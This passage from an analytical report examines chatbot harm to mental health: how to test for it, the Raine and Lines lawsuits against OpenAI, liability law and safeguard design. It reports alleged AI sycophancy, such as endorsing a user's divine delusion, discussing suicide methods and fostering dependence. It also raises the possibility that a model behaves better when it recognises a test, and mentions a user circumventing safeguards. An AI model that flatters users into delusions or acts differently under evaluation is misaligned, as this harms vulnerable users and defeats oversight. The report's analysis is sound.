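6. Keep measuring after release, with new and long-standing users counted separately.

If the trait view is right, the gap between a good and a bad chatbot in the first three steps should be small for every profile. If the system view is right, the gap should be about the same for healthy and vulnerable profiles, and if the combined view is right, it should be wider for vulnerable ones. Comparing the rested and sleepless versions of the same person would show how much a temporary state matters.

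Ten runs are enough to find common failures but not rare ones. A chatbot that fails badly in one conversation out of 100 has a 90% chance of completing ten runs without a bad failure. Testers would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Testers should also use the product as the public gets it, including its standing instructions and any character it plays. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) suggests that a model told to act as a psychotherapist may lose some of the refusals that protect ordinary users. Testers would miss that if they relied on a good score for the underlying model.

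The fifth step is the most important, because without it nobody knows whether the scores predict harm. Ibrahim and colleagues propose tracing how a property of the model changes its behaviour, and how that behaviour then affects people. Once experiments with people have confirmed the link, an automated test of the behaviour can replace further experiments. In the British trial of warmer and colder chatbots, for example, warmth increased attachment but had no detectable effect on mental health within a month. A warmth score could therefore be used as a warning sign of attachment, but this trial gives no basis for using it as one for depression.

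After release, conversation logs show how people really use a chatbot, including events too rare to study in an experiment. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) uses real conversations to evaluate Ash, a chatbot built for mental health. Logs alone don't show what happened to the user afterwards. Ibrahim and colleagues point to research that partly fills this gap by pairing ChatGPT logs with repeated surveys of the same users.

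### Objections to testing with simulated and real patients

Simulated patients may not behave like real ones. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* argues that its simulated patients can detect harm because they got worse after poor care. But a language model playing a fragile patient may get worse only because the role calls for it. Researchers have to compare simulated patients with real ones to show that both would react the same way. *PSI-Bench* (2026) makes this comparison for depression and finds that the two behave differently.

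Asking clinicians whether a simulated user seems realistic is a weaker check. *VERA-MH* (2026) points out that clinicians may be most familiar with talk therapy, while people usually write to chatbots much more directly. Simulated users may also repeat stereotypes about the people they represent, which can look realistic to raters who share them.

*Beyond Simulations* warns that simulated users are often too agreeable. An agreeable user accepts a correction that a deluded person would reject, which makes the chatbot look safer than it is. The same user may also follow a flattering chatbot into a delusion more readily than a real person would, which makes the chatbot look more dangerous than it is. Simulations are therefore better for comparing systems than for estimating how many people they will harm, and even the comparisons need to be checked with real people.

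A chatbot may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which this happened. This is only mildly reassuring because a model could recognise a test without mentioning it, and all nine models they tested date from 2025 or earlier. Tests built from real transcripts should be harder to recognise. Companies can also compare test results with similar conversations after release. If a chatbot does much better in the test, they should not rely on the test score.

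Trials with people at risk raise ethical problems. Researchers can't, for example, give people with psychosis a flattering chatbot to study its effects. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest simulation for such cases. *From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions* (2026) reports that researchers have tested very few mental health systems with patients, partly for ethical, legal and privacy reasons. Deng and colleagues excluded anyone with a serious mental health condition or in psychiatric treatment. This protected the participants but left out the people whom the trait view considers most at risk. Researchers therefore depend most on simulated patients in cases where they have the least human evidence for checking the simulations.

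Some trials could include people at risk without giving anyone a worse chatbot than they already have. When a company develops a version it believes is safer, it could first give that version to a random half of the volunteers, while the others keep the current one for a few months. Clinicians would follow both groups and stop the trial early if either did clearly worse. Companies already run such comparisons for commercial reasons, as OpenAI did before the April 2025 GPT-4o update, and they could also use them to measure users' mental health.

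## Where companies and courts place responsibility

Even a perfect trial would not settle who should answer for the harm. Debates about chatbots often confuse three questions: what caused the harm, who is to blame for it, and who is best placed to prevent it. In the earlier hospital example, a tired nurse picks up the wrong vial and a patient dies. The mistake is a cause of the death, but few people would put all the blame on the nurse, and the managers can most easily prevent the next death.

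Each question needs different evidence. To establish a cause, we need to know what would have happened with a different chatbot. Blame depends on what each party knew and could reasonably have done. Prevention depends on what a safeguard costs and how much harm it avoids, and the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply may have done nothing wrong. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should often make that party pay for accidents anyway, to give it a reason to prevent them.

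### OpenAI's answer in the Raine case

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, killed himself in April 2025 at 16. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him, helped him write a note and advised him to hide signs of his plans from his family.

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company called the death a tragedy but said the full chat history shows it was "not caused by ChatGPT". Raine had told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. According to Carrier Management, the filing also says that ChatGPT had directed Raine to crisis services or people he trusted more than 100 times, and that he had told it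 that people around him ignored his cries for help.

OpenAI also blamed the way Raine used the product. Its lawyers wrote that, to the extent that anything "caused" the death, the causes included his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause*, OpenAI says he broke its rules by using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, using it for self-harm and getting round its safety measures. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that the company also relied on a clause in which users agree not to treat the chatbot's output as their only source of truth. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

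Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have died even without ChatGPT, but they do not establish it, since most people who have such thoughts do not kill themselves. By Rothman and Greenland's definition, ChatGPT's replies were a cause if he would have lived, or lived longer, without them, however high his risk already was. If people did ignore his cries for help, that may have been another cause.

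The referrals are relevant mainly to blame, because they are evidence that OpenAI had tried to build in a safeguard. They don't establish how well it worked. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm. Even if each of 100 referrals followed a different flagged message, more than 250 flagged messages would have received no referral. The same article reports that Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and the chatbot 1,275 times. That comparison is less damaging to OpenAI than it looks, because every referral to a suicide hotline could add to the chatbot's count.

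The arguments about risk factors and misuse also conflict. If Raine had told ChatGPT about years of suicidal thoughts, it was easier to foresee that he would ask it about suicide. A rule against using the chatbot for self-harm suggests that the company expected some users to try. The conflict doesn't prove that OpenAI acted in bad faith, because lawyers answering a complaint normally list every defence they might need, including inconsistent ones.

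For some time, outsiders could not check either side's account against the conversations. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family had quoted selectively, and that it had given the court the transcripts under seal to protect private information. According to a note added in December, the family chose to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

### The lawsuits that followed

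Seven more lawsuits were filed in California courts in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old. Four of the seven had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. They also allege harm to people with no earlier mental health problems, which is the stronger version of the system view. One plaintiff, Allan Brooks, had believed he had made a mathematical discovery. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), which brought such suits together before one judge, lists his case.

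That order covered twelve cases in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By July there were about two dozen. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 cases and that the litigation could last for years. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 cases as of 1 December.

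The newest cases extend beyond GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired in February 2026. Charbel Habib, a civil engineer in Lebanon, is suing over the death of his 15-year-old son Mathias, who killed himself in April 2026. Habib alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, brought up dark existential ideas unprompted and romanticised the deaths of ancient Stoics. The worst of the alleged exchanges took place in late March and April, so if the allegations are true, replacing GPT-4o did not remove the danger.

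Judge Ethan Schulman, who oversees the grouped cases, faces a dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, the families would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless, only that a defect in the design caused the harm. In California, once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service", in which case these rules would not apply and the families would have to prove negligence.

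A federal court in Florida faced the same dispute in 2025, in a suit over a boy who had killed himself after using Character.AI. The court treated the app as a product for the claims about specific design features and let most of the case go ahead. The National Law Review points out that design law is hard to apply to chatbots because engineers do not program each reply and often can't explain it. But the families don't need to explain any particular reply if they can show that different training would have made such replies rarer.

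None of these rulings decides whether a chatbot caused anyone's illness or death. The judge who refused to dismiss the Florida case assumed that the allegations were true, as judges do at that stage. In 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco let another suit over a murder and suicide proceed, but that ruling was about whether the case overlapped too much with one in a state court, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

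On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had done so in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public, and parents in particular, by saying its products were safe when they were not. The states cite encouragement of delusions and suicide as examples, and allege that the company used sycophancy and imitated emotion to make users dependent.

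These suits could succeed without settling the dispute about traits and systems. A state that sues over misleading claims generally has to prove that the claims were misleading, but not that the chatbot made a particular person ill, so a victory would provide little evidence about what caused any one death.

### A plaintiff who had disclosed his diagnosis

Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, sued OpenAI in July 2026. Unusually, his lawyers made his vulnerability central to their argument. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that he had told GPT-4o several times about his diagnosis and medication. In March 2025 he told it that he believed he was the "son of man" but worried that he was "just in a crazy delusion". GPT-4o allegedly replied that he might have a divine calling and that doubt was part of the journey. Later that month,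 after it had allegedly spoken to him as God, he attempted suicide and survived.

Lines's lawyers say he had never had such an intense episode before, or any suicidal thoughts. But they also say he was manic on a flight in February, before the March exchanges, so the illness may have been driving the conversations. They reply, in effect, that his questions about religion had already multiplied after OpenAI's updates that winter. They also cite research finding religious delusions in roughly 15% to 33% of manic episodes. That frequency makes the delusion easier for OpenAI to foresee, but it also makes it more plausible that Lines would have developed one without a chatbot.

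The lawyers cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania as evidence that the company knew the scale of the danger. They put this at about 800,000 people out of 800 million, but 0.07% of 800 million is 560,000. OpenAI published the estimate in October 2025, seven months after Lines's attempt, so on its own it is poor evidence of what the company knew in March.

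The complaint also compares ChatGPT's responses before and after OpenAI changed how it handled distress. On 30 October 2025, after the change, Lines asked to speak with "the I AM", a biblical name for God, and ChatGPT answered that it could not impersonate a divine being. His lawyers conclude that OpenAI could have prevented the delusions all along. One reply is weak evidence for that conclusion, but it suggests that a safer answer to such a request was technically possible. Whether a jury could consider this evidence may depend on the dispute over products and services. In California, plaintiffs normally can't use a later improvement to prove negligence, but in 1974 the state's Supreme Court allowed such evidence in strict liability cases.

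A lasting trait of the user can add to a company's duties as easily as it can excuse the company. OpenAI cited Raine's history in its defense, whereas Lines's lawyers base a claim on his diagnosis. They argue that a company which offers everyone the same chatbot, without changes or warnings for people with severe mental illness, denies those people equal use of it.

This argument implies less privacy for users. In the complaint, the lawyers criticise OpenAI both for storing what amounts to a psychiatric profile of Lines and for failing to act on what he had disclosed. These criticisms are compatible, since the lawyers object to the alleged use of the profile to keep him engaged. But a chatbot can treat someone differently because of a diagnosis mentioned months ago only if the company keeps a record of it.

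### How the law treats fragile victims

The defence that a user was already fragile conflicts with the eggshell skull rule, an old legal rule that makes a wrongdoer liable for the full harm even if the victim was unusually vulnerable. In a 1962 English case, molten metal splashed a worker's lip because his employer had not given him proper protection. The burn set off a cancer in tissue that was already precancerous, and the cancer killed him. The court held the employer liable for the death, although the same burn would have healed on most people. American courts apply the rule too. The rule assumes the combined view and makes the party responsible for the exposure pay.

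The rule applies only after the defendant has done something wrong, so a chatbot's reply is not unlawful merely because it upsets a fragile person. The defendant also pays only for the harm the wrong added. If the chatbot worsened a user's existing illness, OpenAI would owe compensation only for the worsening.

In California, plaintiffs also have to prove that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. It need not have been the only factor, but it generally does not count if the same harm would have happened anyway. The standard of proof in civil cases is "more likely than not", which means a probability above 50%. In the hypothetical from the start of this report, 25 of every 30 vulnerable users harmed with the flattering system would have been fine with the careful one, so any one of them has an 83% chance of having been harmed because of the system. For robust users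 the figure is one in two, or 50%, which falls just short of the standard.

On those figures, vulnerable users have the better case on causation, the opposite of what the defence suggests. But if the flattering system raised their risk only from 5 to 9, the chance that it caused a given vulnerable user's harm would be 44%, and none of them could win on the statistics alone.

Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold anyone liable for a suicide because they saw it as the person's own free act. They made exceptions, such as when the defendant's wrongful act had produced an impulse the person could not control. In 1988 the California Supreme Court ruled that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to refer him to a psychiatrist, since they were not therapists. OpenAI could compare a general chatbot to those pastors. The families could reply that they are suing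 over the design of a product that OpenAI sells and that hundreds of millions of people use, which pastoral counselling is not.

The rule on misuse leans towards the system view. Manufacturers have to design for foreseeable uses of a product, including careless and forbidden ones. Car makers have to allow for crashes. In California, misuse is a complete defence to strict liability only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and so counts as the sole cause of the harm. A lonely teenager's questions to a chatbot about suicide would hardly meet that test. A user's weeks-long effort to defeat the safeguards would come closer, but OpenAI would still have to explain why it could not have expected that.

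Ordinary carelessness by the user can still reduce the damages through comparative fault. If a jury sets the damages at $1 million and assigns 20% of the fault to the user, the company pays $800,000. Jurors are dividing blame according to how far each party fell short of reasonable care, so these shares have to add up to 100%, unlike the shares of harm that each cause accounts for. Comparative fault therefore concerns what the user did. Having bipolar disorder is not careless, and jurors in California judge a teenager against a reasonably careful person of the same age. OpenAI's point about Raine getting around the safety measures is relevant to comparative fault, but its point about his risk factors is not.

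Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort that person's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies even if nobody intended this effect. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

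The ban requires both a vulnerable person and a system that exploits the vulnerability, but it covers only some kinds of vulnerability. The Act takes its definition of disability from an earlier directive, which refers to long-term impairments. Its examples of a social or economic situation are extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority. Bipolar disorder would probably qualify, but two nights without sleep probably would not, and grief is doubtful. Article 5(1)(a) bans harmful manipulation of anyone, but it requires manipulative or deceptive techniques, and a lawyer could dispute whether ordinary flattery is one.

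### Safeguards for some users and for everyone

Companies can choose safeguards before courts rule, and their choice depends on where they think the harm comes from. In September 2025, after the Raine suit, OpenAI introduced parental controls that let parents limit how a teenager uses ChatGPT and receive alerts about possible distress. In February 2026, it announced a "trusted contact" feature that lets an adult name someone for ChatGPT to notify if the adult seems to need support. OpenAI has also changed how its models respond to everyone who shows distress.

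| Safeguard | View behind it | What the company has to know | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age checks | Some groups are more easily harmed | The user's age | Privacy; restrictions on adults taken for minors |
| Parental controls | Some groups are more easily harmed | Which adult is the parent | The teenager's privacy |
| Trusted contacts | Anyone may enter a dangerous state | Signs of a crisis | False alarms that reveal private conversations |
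| Ending all talk of self-harm | The system is dangerous on this subject | The subject | Lost support for people who need to talk |
| Training the model to flatter less | The system is dangerous in general | Nothing about the user | Replies that some users like less |

Altman's remark about a small, fragile percentage of users suggests safeguards like those in the first rows. These safeguards depend on someone noticing the danger in advance. Parents have to switch on the controls, but Charbel Habib says the family was never worried about ChatGPT. Adults have to name a trusted contact while they are well, and the most isolated users may have nobody to name.

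Training the model to flatter less avoids all of this, and because of the prevention paradox it could prevent more harm even if its effect on each person is small. Only the company can do this training, but it can see only the conversation, while a sister may know that her brother has not slept for three days. There is a good case for using both kinds of safeguard, as long as companies don't cite the controls as a reason not to change the model.

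### The case against both approaches

Xu and colleagues, who proposed the idea of a "vulnerability situation", reject the two usual ways of protecting users. One is uniform restriction, in which a chatbot refuses to discuss certain subjects or drops its warm phrasing with everyone. The other is special rules for listed groups such as minors, older adults or people with a psychiatric diagnosis.

Xu and colleagues object to uniform restriction mainly because it treats the wording of replies as the source of harm. They compare a chatbot that says "I understand, and I am here" with one that says "That sounds difficult; here are some options", and argue that both can do the same damage if they are available without limit. Restriction also takes support away from people who benefit from it. Losing a sympathetic chatbot does not give users a friend, so some will move to role-play communities or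 to open models that run without any safeguards, where nobody can see what happens to them.

Deccan Chronicle's *California Man With Bipolar Disorder Says ChatGPT Fueled Delusions* reports that Lines's suit demands that OpenAI automatically end every conversation about self-harm. Such a rule might have interrupted the conversation in which he was in danger, but it would also cut off a person who has just found the courage to mention such thoughts for the first time.

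How much the movement of users matters depends on numbers that Xu and colleagues do not give. Suppose a restriction halves the risk for users who stay, while those who leave end up with a service three times as risky as the original. If a share *m* of users leaves, the average risk, compared with 1 before the change, is

0.5 × (1 − *m*) + 3 × *m*.

This exceeds 1 only when *m* is more than 20%. A small loss of users would not cancel the benefit unless most of those who leave are at the highest risk, which is quite possible.

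Xu and colleagues argue that group rules fail because the list of groups can never be complete and its entries overlap. They describe a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. If the chatbot applies the strictest rule that fits, the people with the most troubles get the most restrictions. If it applies whichever rule comes first, the protection is arbitrary. A user who belongs to no listed group gets no protection, even in the week after losing a job.

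Labelling people fragile can also stigmatise them, and it gives the company an excuse to overrule what they say they need. Users who learn that mentioning a diagnosis brings restrictions will stop mentioning it, and the chatbot will then lack information that might have helped it answer safely.

Xu and colleagues want chatbots to respond to the situation in the conversation, within four limits. The chatbot should infer no more about the user than its reply requires. Its assessment should expire when the situation ends. Users should be able to dispute the assessment, and doing so should have some effect on what follows. Intrusive measures should be proportionate to the danger and reversible where possible.

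Two of these limits make it harder for the framework to prevent the harms it is meant to prevent. As Xu and colleagues stress, growing attachment shows only across many conversations, so an assessment that expires with each situation cannot track it. Tracking it would require keeping some record of the relationship, which would look much like the profile they want to avoid. The right to dispute an assessment is most likely to fail when a user has delusions. A man who believes he is the son of God will object to a chatbot that doubts it, and if his objection makes the chatbot back down, the safeguard has become another form of sycophancy. The chatbot could change its tone in response and still refuse to endorse the belief.

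The objections to uniform restriction also do not apply to every change that affects all users. A model trained not to endorse delusions follows the same rule with everyone, but it can still discuss painful subjects and be kind about them. Xu and colleagues criticise bans on subjects or on warmth. Their own proposal would require changing the model for everyone, since the model would have to recognise dangerous situations involving users it knows nothing about.

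### What happened with gambling

Governments and companies have had a similar argument about gambling. For decades the industry promoted "responsible gambling", with advice on the odds, voluntary spending limits, helplines and schemes that let people ask casinos to turn them away. In the Reno model, an influential 2004 statement of this approach, the final decision to gamble belongs to the individual, who should be able to make an informed choice. On this view, most people gamble safely, and protection should focus on the minority who can't.

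In 2024 the *Lancet Public Health* Commission on gambling rejected that emphasis, arguing that talk of responsible gambling draws attention to individuals' behaviour and away from the products and the companies that sell them. It estimated that gambling disorder may affect 15.8% of adults who use online casinos or slot games and 8.9% of those who bet on sports. It called on governments to restrict advertising and access and to set compulsory limits, instead of leaving gamblers to protect themselves.

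People already prone to trouble may prefer online slots, so the difference between products doesn't prove that online slots are more harmful. Stronger evidence comes from Norway, which removed its slot machines in 2007, changing the games available to the same population. Calls to the national gambling helpline fell, and surveys found little sign that players had moved to other games in large numbers. Voluntary schemes, by contrast, reach only a minority of people with gambling problems, because people must first admit that they have a problem.

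Chatbots offer most users far more benefit than slot machines do, so there is no comparable case for removing them. The closer parallel is Norway's next step, when it introduced new machines with compulsory limits on losses. The change also covered the whole country at once. If a single AI company makes its chatbot less flattering, its users can switch to a rival's. A rule that covered every large provider would make that harder, though people could still run an open model on their own computers.
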